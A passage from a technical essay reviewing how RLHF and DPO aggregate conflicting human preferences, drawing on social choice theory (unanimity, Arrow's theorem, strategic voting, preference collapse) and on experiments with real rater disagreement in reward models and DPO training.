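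Without the limit on length, the failure disappears, because the model could keep the rater's direction and widen all the gaps together. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget that the fit has to divide among comparisons, with most of it going to pairs with large differences in features and to kinds of difference that occur often. With several raters, dissenting votes keep the best gaps finite even without a limit, which is why the earlier example with five raters fails even though its weights can be any size.

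So disagreement can cause the failure, but it is not the only cause. Developers may impose a similar limit when they penalise large weights or stop training early.

### More flexible scores

Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when developers replace a linear score with a polynomial in the features, whatever degree they fix in advance. This can happen with only two features and three raters, two of whom rank responses by the first feature and one by the second.

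The proof places the responses so that every gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss in the second. Scores that fall as either feature rises put these responses in the majority's order and fit the votes as well as any others could. With enough responses, no other polynomial of the chosen degree gives the same scores. The proof then adds a response close to one of these, with slightly more of both features. All three raters prefer the new response to the one beside it, but the fitted polynomial gives it a lower score.

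They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The result holds for any fixed number of units, provided there are at least two, and for suitable limits on the size of the weights. Such a network divides the feature space into regions and is linear within each. For the proof, they choose a function made of such pieces and place enough responses on each piece that every best-fitting network must match the function around the pair that matters.

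The number of responses in these constructions grows quickly with the complexity of the model. The construction for a polynomial of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses to a single prompt, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The network construction uses 27 responses for two hidden units and about 1.5 million for a hundred. Smaller examples may exist. The proofs fix the model first and then build a dataset on which it violates unanimity. If the compared responses were fixed first, a model with enough freedom could give each one its own score, and unanimity would hold among them.

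### Spreading the comparisons evenly

The other option is to change the data. A linear model compares two responses only by the difference between their features. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which these differences point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. They prove that the linear fit then respects unanimity, even for pairs that no rater compared, as long as at least two raters have different tastes.

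Because such data are distributed the same way in every direction, each rater's share of the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that rater's weights. Suppose θ gave a lower score to some change that every rater likes. Turning θ towards that change, without altering its length, can shrink its angle to every rater's weights. This would reduce the loss on every rater's votes, so the original θ could not have been the best fit.

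The Bradley-Terry fit can still violate unanimity when the directions are evenly spread but the lengths are unequal. Lengths are easier to correct than directions, because developers can rescale every difference to length 1 before computing the loss. In the example with S, T and U, rescaling alone puts T narrowly back above U. To even out the directions, developers would have to give more weight to rare kinds of difference or collect new comparisons, and a large model's features have thousands of dimensions to cover.

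Even ideal data don't make the fitted model follow the majority, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If a share p of raters has one set of weights and the rest have another, majority rule switches abruptly from the first set to the second as p falls below one half. A gradual change may be preferable.

Like the correction for near-duplicates, this remedy depends on how one measures the response space. If developers doubled the scale of one feature, the weighted sums could still express exactly the same rankings, but an even spread of comparisons would become uneven. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding offers any meaningful standard of evenness. If the frequency of comparisons reflects the situations in which people will use the model, evening it out could be a mistake.

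### Whether to expect this in large networks

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deeper networks on frozen embeddings and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but nobody has proved this. A proof would show that bad datasets exist for every such network, but not that ordinary preference data resemble those datasets.

Failures may be less common in practice. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the embedding together with the final layer, so the features can adapt to distinctions that raters care about. A large network is also far more flexible than a model with two feature weights. However, Dong and colleagues prove that joint training does not always find the best level of detail. Flexibility in fitting the compared responses also does not determine how the network will score new ones, which make up nearly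 everything the policy writes.

The proofs suggest where a reward model might reverse a unanimous preference. In each proof, the reversed pair differs only slightly, and the small improvement that everyone wants also changes some quality that has a strong effect elsewhere in the data. A plausible example is an answer that corrects a minor error by adding a sentence, when most comparisons in the data favor shorter answers. Every rater might prefer the corrected answer, while the reward model gives it a lower score for its length. I would expect errors of this kind in large reward models, but I would be surprised if they reversed unanimous preferences between very different answers.

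Small reversals can still matter after optimisation. In the example with one rater, U leads T by only 0.09, but at β = 0.1 RLHF would raise U's probability about 2.6 times as much as T's.

Developers would rarely notice such failures, because data with one rater per prompt cannot show that a preference is unanimous, and large groups of raters rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the problem is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where an AI model judges responses against them. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. Their paper and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* are theoretical, so neither estimates how often trained reward models do this.

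### Whether DPO has the same problems

DPO depends on sampling in the same way as RLHF, and Shirali and colleagues state their result for DPO. Near-duplicates therefore affect DPO too.

Unanimity failures carry over exactly when the policy has a matching form. Suppose the policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(θ · φ(y)) / Z

DPO's implicit score is then β · θ · φ(y), plus a constant that is the same for every response. This is a linear reward with rescaled weights, so DPO finds the same scores as a linear reward model and gets the same unanimous pairs wrong. The results for polynomials and one-layer networks also apply to DPO if the log-ratio between the policy and its reference has that form.

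A real language model's log-ratio is a sum over tokens and fits none of these descriptions, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. The cause of the failure is still present, because DPO's loss also rewards wide gaps and the same weights determine every response's probability. But a policy and a separate reward model can have different limits, so DPO and RLHF may get different unanimous pairs wrong.

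## How raters and trained models differ from voters and winners

Elections and preference training also differ in who votes and in what the votes produce. An election has one winner, while training gives every response a probability. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) examined such differences to see which results from voting theory still apply. They divide preference learning into two problems: extending raters' judgments to new text, and combining judgments that conflict. In their view, researchers have worked almost entirely on the first.

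### Raters who judge a few pairs

In an election the same people judge all the candidates, but in preference learning different raters may judge different pairs of responses. Suppose three raters like brevity and two like detail. Only the first three compare A with B, and they all prefer A. Only the other two judge the remaining pairs, and they both prefer B to C and C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, every response has the same number of wins. RLHF and DPO then leave the reference policy unchanged, although all five raters think C is worse than B. Random assignment makes this unlikely in a large dataset, but it could happen if separate groups of raters work on separate batches.

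Developers also choose the raters, who act as the electorate. Mishra (2023) notes in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers, and that about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group of raters with the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people a model affects elect representatives.

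Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, works out how large a sample of votes needs to be to stand in for a whole population. For yes-or-no questions, if the sample is large enough, the model that agrees with the most sampled votes will agree with nearly as much of the population as any available model could. More flexible models need larger samples, and halving the permitted error requires at least four times as many votes. The guarantee applies only if the raters are a random sample of the people the model is meant to serve, and a team of contractors isn't. It also doesn't cover Bradley-Terry training, which optimizes a different objective. The five raters' votes agree with the ranking A, B, C in 11 of 15 comparisons and with B, A, C in only 10, but Bradley-Terry training ranks B first.

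### Finding a fact and settling a dispute

People sometimes vote to find out what is true, as a jury does, and sometimes to decide what to do when they want different things. Suppose each rater has a 60 percent chance of picking the correct one of two drug doses. If 101 raters judge independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. Now suppose 60 percent of people prefer short answers to long ones. A sample of 101 raters would produce much the same votes, but the minority would not be mistaken.

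The usual justification for fitting Bradley-Terry scores assumes that raters are trying to identify a fact. According to a 2025 summary of *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, the model treats comparisons as noisy estimates of one truth that all raters share. When raters have different values, the summary recommends judging a method by the axioms it satisfies.

If the five raters are estimating a shared truth, there is a good reason to rank B first. B did much better than A against C, which is evidence that B is better than A, just as two chess players' results against a common opponent are evidence about which of them is stronger. C's influence on the result is therefore useful for questions of fact, but the objection from supporters of majority rule still applies to questions of taste.

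Even for questions of fact, the best estimate depends on how raters make mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model assumes they make fewer mistakes when one response is much better than the other. If they were equally likely to misjudge every pair, the most probable ranking would be the one that contradicts the fewest votes. This is the Kemeny ranking, which puts A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat raters' mistakes and conflicting values alike, as hidden context. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores still rank responses by their average value if the deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The distribution can be normal, uniform or almost any other reasonable shape.

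The ranking can go wrong when some responses are harder to judge than others. In one simulation, each response is a number between 0 and 1. Raters value a response below 0.8 at its own number, but they value a response of 0.8 or more at either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. The response 0.9 therefore has a higher average value than the response 0.7, but a lower Borda score (0.5 compared with 0.8). The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores.

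A developer could average out disagreement on factual prompts and preserve it on matters of taste. The developer would first have to sort the disagreements, but a single response can contain both a factual error and a style that divides raters.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Stated in full, Arrow's theorem is that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all five of these conditions:

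| Condition | Do RLHF and DPO meet it? |
|---|---|
| The rule works for every combination of individual rankings | Yes, with a small penalty to keep scores finite |
| The result is a complete, consistent ranking | Yes, because every response has a score |
| If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B | Yes, if the scores are unrestricted |
| The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two | No |
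| No single person's ranking always prevails | Yes |

Conitzer and colleagues write that voting theorists also usually give up the fourth condition, independence. They say that a rule based on rankings must give up some independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and vetoes.

The theorem applies even though raters never submit complete rankings. A method that needs only a few comparisons from each person would also work for people who have complete rankings, so having less information can't help it meet all five conditions. Qiu proves versions of the theorem for rules that use only a random sample of people's rankings on a random sample of issues. Like Arrow's original, these versions require issues with at least three options.

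The theorem would not apply if only certain combinations of rankings could occur. For example, if an odd number of raters differed only in their ideal answer length, majority rule would meet the other four conditions. The theorem also does not apply to methods that don't produce a ranking, such as NLHF.

Mishra applies Arrow's theorem directly to RLHF and concludes that there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI democratically. But the theorem shows that no rule has all five properties, and the lack of a unique choice arises because many rules have four of them. Mishra also recommends that developers publish the rule they use. That recommendation doesn't depend on the theorem, since it follows from the fact that different rules can select different responses from the same votes.

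Mishra also relies on the economist Amartya Sen's proof that no rule can always respect both private choices and unanimous preferences. In Sen's example, two people, Prude and Lewd, consider who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude did.

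The theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences lead to a conflict, so it does not support Mishra's inference that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's example depends on people caring about what others read. Mishra's own example, with three statements about a political party, contains no conflict, since one of the statements is consistent with both people's rights and with every unanimous preference.

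Dai and Fleisig similarly warn against misreading Arrow to mean that direct public input can't work. They argue that which properties a rule should have depends on the decision. They also rewrite several axioms to cover responses and raters outside the training data. Their version of Condorcet consistency requires a response to score higher whenever the average difference in raters' values favours it by more than some margin. They describe this as capturing majority preference, but an average can favour the minority's choice. In the first set of values for the five raters, B averages 0.70 and A averages 0.36, so the rewritten axiom requires B to score higher even though A is the Condorcet winner.

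### Raters who could gain by misreporting

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from voters' rankings and at least three options can win, either one particular voter always gets their favorite outcome or some voter can sometimes gain by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can manipulate Borda this way, so raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

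Suppose that, among the five raters, one who likes brevity reports A, C, B instead of their true ranking of A, B, C. This rater already puts A first and can't give it any more wins, but the false report moves one win from B to C. The totals become six for A, six for B and three for C, so A and B tie. If a second rater does the same, A comes first. The table shows how one false report affects the trained policy when the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability.

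| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, β = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| One false report, β = 1 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Honest reports, β = 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| One false report, β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The figures are the same for RLHF and DPO, because both depend only on the win totals. But the lie doesn't always help the rater. If the rater values A at 0.6, B at 0.5 and C at 0, as in the first set of values, the lie raises the expected value of a response from 0.50 to 0.55 at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the lie lowers it from 0.48 to 0.45, because the model writes the clumsy answer more often. A weaker KL penalty therefore makes this kind of lie more attractive.

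Nobody in the example could gain by lying if developers used a maximal lottery. The raters who like brevity already get A every time, and the other two already vote against A on both of its pairs. In other cases people could gain by lying, as follows from Gibbard's 1977 extension of the theorem to lotteries. He showed that if nobody can ever gain by lying, the rule must be a random mixture of rules that either let one person decide or only ever choose between two fixed options. Random dictatorship is such a mixture, so a model that memorises a single label from a random rater gives that rater no reason to lie.

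Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if a method never lets any of k raters gain by lying, it can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility. They also show that, for one existing method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater steers the policy by pretending to care strongly about a quality that matters to nobody.

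The proposed remedy is to estimate separate weights for each rater and take the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters' weights for detail are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 4. If the last rater exaggerates and appears to have a weight of 40, the mean rises from 0.8 to 8 but the median stays at 1. The method removes most of the incentive to lie, and the remaining incentive shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. However, developers must know who made each comparison, and the model must be able to vary each feature of its responses independently.

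All these results show that a rater can benefit from lying, but they don't show that raters have the information to do it. A rater who has no idea how others will vote should be honest, because if every response seems equally likely to do well with the others, whichever one the rater puts first has the best chance of winning. The lie in the example requires knowing that B is a serious rival to A and that C is not. InstructGPT's contractors might have guessed this, since they saw between four and nine responses at once.

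A rater who sees only one pair of responses to a prompt can't help the one they prefer by voting against it. They could still try to teach the model to avoid thoroughness by choosing clumsy answers over thorough ones on many prompts, but they would have to do so without seeing any effect.

Dai and Fleisig call strategic voting a "less pressing concern" when there are very many responses and training produces scores instead of one winner. They consider poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases more common problems. This seems right for paid contractors, who may never use the finished model. If the developer checks contractors' work against researchers' judgments, the contractors have a stronger reason to guess what the researchers would say than to promote their own tastes. Strategic votes would more likely come from an organised group of users who want to change a model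 they use every day.

### How the reference policy affects the result

An election result depends only on the votes, but a trained policy also depends on the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. With the five raters' votes and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of producing B rather than A by about 1.36. If the reference policy favours A by more than 1.36 to 1, for instance by 60 to 40, the trained model still produces A more often than B. At β = 0.1, the reference policy would have to favour A by more than 21 to 1 for this to happen.

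Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the reference policy's influence a bias because it remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30. If the reference policy favours apples by 79 to 21, the policy trained at β = 1 favours them by 90 to 10. Using other standard measures of distance from the reference policy doesn't remove the effect.

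The effect can be very large for individual texts. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from the open models Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. Within most pairs, the reference policy gave nearly all the probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect differences in length are a cause. But the odds between two particular texts probably overstate the problem, because users care more about whether they get a short answer or a thorough one, and many texts contribute to the probability of each kind.

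*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning methods, lists SimPO and ORPO as methods that don't use a reference policy. It also lists MRPO, which averages several reference policies, but developers still have to decide which earlier models should influence the result.

### How small majorities become certainties

If 51 percent of raters prefer one of two responses, and the reference policy produces both equally often, RLHF with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.01 trains the model to produce the majority's response 98 percent of the time. If developers remove the penalty, the model never produces the response that 49 percent prefer.

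The survey calls this outcome preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term, also use it for a collapse that happens with the penalty in place. If the reference policy almost never produces one of two responses, the trained policy almost never will either, even if most people prefer that response. Reducing β worsens the first kind of collapse but can help with the second by letting the raters' scores outweigh the reference policy, so no single β is sure to prevent both.

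*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects to choosing one response when no Condorcet winner exists, because a model that always gives the same answer can't reflect a lack of consensus. Similarly, Conitzer and colleagues note that any single answer to a controversial question leaves out some relevant considerations. They suggest either varying the answer or listing several responses in one reply, chosen so that together they represent what people want. A list would show every user the range of views, while varying the answer would show each user only one.

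### Matching the raters' split

Xiao and colleagues' alternative to standard RLHF is preference matching, in which the model produces each response in proportion to the exponential of its score:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum over all responses z of: exp(r(z)))

With two responses, this reproduces the raters' split exactly. To train such a policy, developers replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output and maximise

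average of r(y) − log π(y) over responses from π

Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, this is the only adjustment to the reward that produces matching. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every possible text the same probability.

That equivalence is a problem because nearly all possible texts are nonsense. Suppose there are one good response and 1,000 bad ones, and 99 percent of raters prefer the good response to each bad one. Matching gives the good response a probability of only 9 percent, because the small shares of the bad ones add up. In experiments with OPT-1.3B, the method failed to produce natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF.

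The researchers then limited matching to responses that the reference policy gives a high enough probability, and kept an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. For Llama 2 7B with β = 1, this reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. Average response length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6. So the method matched preferences better but produced less fluent text, and it still relied on the reference policy to determine which responses to match. The test compared the policy with the reward model, not with the raters.

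That difference matters when no set of scores fits the votes. For the five raters, matching gives the same policy as RLHF with β = 1 and an even reference policy. That policy produces A less often than B, although 60 percent of raters prefer A, and it produces C in one answer out of nine, although every rater prefers B to C. Matching is also a poor goal for questions of fact, where a model shouldn't give the wrong answer just because some raters chose it. Xiao and colleagues accept this and require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

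In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues set out three criteria for a trained model's distribution:

- **Preference matching:** if some distribution reproduces every win rate, the method must return it. Such a distribution exists only when Bradley-Terry scores fit the votes exactly.
- **Preference equivalence:** if the votes treat two responses symmetrically, both must have the same probability. In a three-way cycle with equal margins, each response must get a third.
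- **Group preference matching:** this is the proportional standard from the discussion of majority rule. Each group's votes must fit the Bradley-Terry model, and its share of the probability follows its matching distribution.

They prove that RLHF meets the first two criteria and can fail the third. But the proof converts the reward model's scores directly into probabilities, which amounts to assuming β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. In the three-way cycle, the final policy gives each response a probability of one third only if the reference policy already did.

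The group distribution can depend on how developers divide the raters if the model only has to fit each group's win rates, although the paper states that it doesn't. Suppose half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Treated as one group, they split evenly on every pair, so each response gets a third. Treated as two groups, they give A and C half each, and B gets nothing. The paper's claim holds under the stricter condition that each group's complete rankings follow the model. The target is then each response's share of first places, which the paper also suggests as a practical approximation. This is again random dictatorship, which ignores compromises that nobody ranks first but gives raters no reason to lie.

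### Voting axioms with a KL penalty

Voting theorists usually analyse rules without a reference policy, but nearly all developers train with a KL penalty. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) studies how this penalty changes which axioms each method satisfies. It proves that the penalty improves the properties of maximal lotteries, the rule behind NLHF, but that Borda still fails key axioms. The paper presents this as a reason to prefer methods like NLHF to standard RLHF.

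One advantage of the penalty is that it makes NLHF less sensitive to a few labels. With two responses and no penalty, NLHF switches from never producing a response to always producing it when its support rises from 49 to 51 percent. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the same change raises the response's probability from 47.5 to 52.5 percent. But the penalty also weakens the guarantee that attracts supporters of majority rule, since a strong enough penalty makes NLHF favour B among the five raters' responses.

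## What experiments with human ratings show

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs, worked examples and simulated raters. A few teams have trained models on ratings from real people who disagreed. Of these, Ali and colleagues most directly tested how the handling of disagreement affects the result.

In one study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale. This produced 27,375 ratings, with about three people rating each of the 1,761 responses. The responses came from a model with no safety filtering, so some were openly abusive. Ratings of the same response usually varied.

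### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets, each using a different rule for handling disagreement. They used DPO to train seven models, of one to 14 billion parameters, on each set. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score compared with the same models without this training.

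| Rule for disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Use the most frequent rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than using only the most frequent rating for each response. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But the rules also changed the amount of data. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 toxicity ratings, while three of the other rules leave 1,761, one per response. Full agreement leaves only about 260, so its poor result may reflect a lack of data.

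A likely reason averaging did better than taking the most frequent rating is that the latter works badly with so few raters. If two raters disagree, or three give three different ratings, no rating is the most frequent and the rule picks one at random. In those cases it amounts to using a single rater, which would explain why taking the most frequent rating and using a single rater gave similar results. The number of ratings doesn't explain why averaging did better, since both rules leave one rating per response.

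The success of averaging is consistent with either view of disagreement. If raters have different values, an average takes all of those values into account. If they share a standard but make independent errors in applying it, averaging three ratings cuts the typical error by about 42 percent. The results don't distinguish between these explanations because the AI judge applied one definition of toxicity to every response, so a lower score doesn't show whose idea of toxicity the model learned.

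The experiment also doesn't test whether majority labels make training follow Copeland's rule. That result applies to majority votes on which of two responses is better, but Ali and colleagues took the majority rating of each response separately.

Toxicity fell less when the rating scale was coarser. With every rating kept, it fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point version and 0.198 with a binary version. DPO uses only which of two responses has the higher rating, not how strongly it was preferred, so the finer scale may have helped mainly by supplying more usable comparisons. A coarser scale produces more ties, and the binary version also drops neutral ratings.

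### Training on different groups of raters

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups to test whether the choice of raters affects the trained model. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

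So DPO passes on differences between groups of raters, and these differences probably involve more than leniency. Conservative and Black participants tended to give higher ratings for emotional awareness, but adding a point to every rating would not change the order of the responses. The groups must also have ordered some responses differently, or differed in how consistently they rated them.

However, raters within the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for each group. A developer who gave each group its own model would still have to combine many conflicting ratings within each group.

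### Why DPO against GRPO doesn't settle the matter

Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those whose reward is above the group's average. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for GRPO, and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.029 for GRPO.

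This experiment leaves out RLHF's reward model, so it isn't a full comparison of direct fitting with RLHF. In the extended version of the paper, Ali and colleagues describe a fixed table that converts human ratings into rewards. A response gets a reward of 1 if a rater strongly disagrees that it is toxic, 0.8 if the rater disagrees, and 0.5, 0.2 or 0 for the remaining ratings. They don't describe a learned model that, like RLHF's reward model, could extend these rewards to new responses.

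The two methods can also favour different responses when raters disagree. Suppose two of three raters strongly disagree that response X is toxic, and the third strongly agrees. All three disagree that response Y is toxic, but not strongly. The average reward is 0.67 for X and 0.8 for Y, so maximising this reward favours Y. But a random rating of X is better than a random rating of Y two times out of three, so DPO favours X. This is because maximising the fixed rewards maximises something like average utility, while DPO follows the Borda count.

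In a more informative comparison within DPO, training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but adding the comparisons for emotional awareness shrank the reduction to 0.159. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount with or without the toxicity data. The two goals sometimes conflict, since people also rated 20.8 percent of the emotionally aware responses as toxic. Once the comparisons are in one dataset, DPO gets no information about which quality each one concerned.

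### Whether reward models notice disagreement

If every vote is kept, Bradley-Terry training should produce a small score gap when raters are split and a large one when they agree. Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences tested whether this holds for new responses. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response. After the researchers excluded ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

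Reward models trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct were tested on 500 new examples from each dataset. The first test checked whether the model gave the higher score to the response that raters chose. The second checked whether its scores could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. This was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

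| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

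The ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing at finding disagreement, even when trained on every label. Size didn't help, since two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

Keeping every label made the models less certain in general, as expected, but they still didn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted chance that a rater would prefer the model's favoured response fell from 79 to 67 percent. On pairs where raters agreed that the responses were about equal, it fell from 66 to 58 percent.

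This is consistent with the proofs, which concern responses that raters have already compared and scores that can take any value. But it means developers can't rely on a small score gap to identify new pairs that divide raters. Responses that divide people may often differ sharply in length or style, and a model that gives each response a single score may score one much higher than the other.

The distributional models detect some of this disagreement. The earlier mean-and-variance model, which uses the method Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, finds divisive pairs better than chance but is much worse than an ordinary reward model at choosing the preferred response. Zhang and colleagues improved it by training on ties and strength of preference, and by allowing a rater's opinions of two similar responses to be correlated. Their version was as accurate as an ordinary reward model, but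 its detection scores, around 0.6, are still modest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had originally tested their method on a different kind of conflict, using Anthropic's public comparisons, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on these comparisons and tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1 percent for the model trained on both.

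The best distributional model reduced this to 13.4 percent when the researchers ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate of their value. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model trained on both. Without the pessimistic ranking, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1 percent of the time, so the improvement came from that ranking, which the distributions made possible. The test compared reward scores and didn't train a chatbot on them. The conflict also came from two sets of instructions, and that kind of conflict may be easier to detect than differences in taste.

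### AI judges and acceptable alternatives

Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner for 73.8 percent of the divisive pairs and 73.1 percent of the pairs on which people agreed. Among the divisive prompts they found in the benchmark WildBench were 21 where some responses complied with a request and others refused. The judge always preferred the response that complied. Benchmarks of this kind can give a model a higher score for taking one side of a real dispute, which matters because many studies of disagreement use AI judges to measure success.

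Asking for a single winner can also make raters seem more divided than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts for which three people judged the responses. It reports that 79.4 percent of the prompts had more than one response that at least two of the three people accepted, while only 19.6 percent had exactly one. Counting every accepted response, instead of only the winner, also reversed the order of the top two in the overall ranking. People who disagree about which answer is best may therefore accept several of the same answers, although 107 prompts are too few to establish how general this is.

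### What happens to minority opinions under DPO

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tracked majority and minority preferences during DPO training. They took survey questions on global issues and the answers people gave in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, then had GPT-3.5 write a response for each answer. In each training pair, the preferred response expressed an opinion sampled according to its popularity in the country surveyed, and the rejected response expressed a different opinion chosen at random. They trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, which are small by current standards.

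Yao and colleagues tracked the reward margin, which is the preferred response's implicit score minus the rejected one's. The margin grew during training for the most common opinions, but it was negative and kept falling for the least common ones. They take this as evidence that DPO handles minority preferences badly.

A correct fit should produce negative margins when raters disagree. If three of five raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting score gap is 0.41 in A's favour. The margin is then +0.41 for the three who chose A and −0.41 for the two who chose B. No single score gap could give both groups a positive margin.

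Their other finding is more telling. The distribution of opinions that the model expressed moved further from the country's actual distribution as DPO training went on. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. Write p(y) for an opinion's share of the population. If the rejected opinions are evenly distributed, the best scores are log p(y), plus a constant. DPO's optimal policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β) / Z

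Suppose 60 percent of a population holds one opinion and 40 percent holds another, and supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model to express them in those proportions. At β = 1, DPO multiplies each share by itself and rescales the results to total 100 percent, giving 69 and 31 percent. At β = 0.1, the majority opinion reaches about 99 percent. This happens because the population's preferences enter twice, through the reference policy and through the comparisons. RLHF has the same optimal policy, so it should also exaggerate the majority's share, but the experiments didn't include it.

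The researchers' own method, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), avoids this by training the model to respond in two steps. The model first chooses an opinion, and one part of the loss keeps the frequency of each opinion close to its share in the population. It then writes a response expressing that opinion, and a DPO loss improves the writing. In their tests, GDPO moved the model towards the target distribution. They also tried it on Amazon film reviews, where the model chooses a star rating before writing the review.

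GDPO needs a list of the possible opinions and a record of which one each response expresses. Both are easy to get for survey answers and star ratings but much harder to get for general requests, where raters may disagree about several things at once.

### Treating dissent as error

*RE-PO* discounts raters who seem unreliable, which is nearly the opposite of Ali and colleagues' approach. It tests this method on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters. The table shows how often each trained model beat the reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for length.

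| Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The improvements were similar with a second AI judge. Most raters ended up with estimated reliabilities close to 1, but a minority had clearly lower ones, whatever the starting value.

The method can do more than discount a dissenting vote. Let p be the model's current estimate that the response a rater chose is the correct one, and η_k that rater's estimated reliability. The weight on the rater's label is

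w = p · η_k / (p · η_k + (1 − p) · (1 − η_k))

Training then counts the label as a vote of weight w for the chosen response and 1 − w for the other. Suppose the model assigns a 90 percent probability to A being better than B, and a rater with reliability 0.9 chooses B. Then w is 0.5, and the vote has no net effect. If the rater's reliability is 0.7, w is about 0.21, so a vote for B counts mostly as a vote for A.

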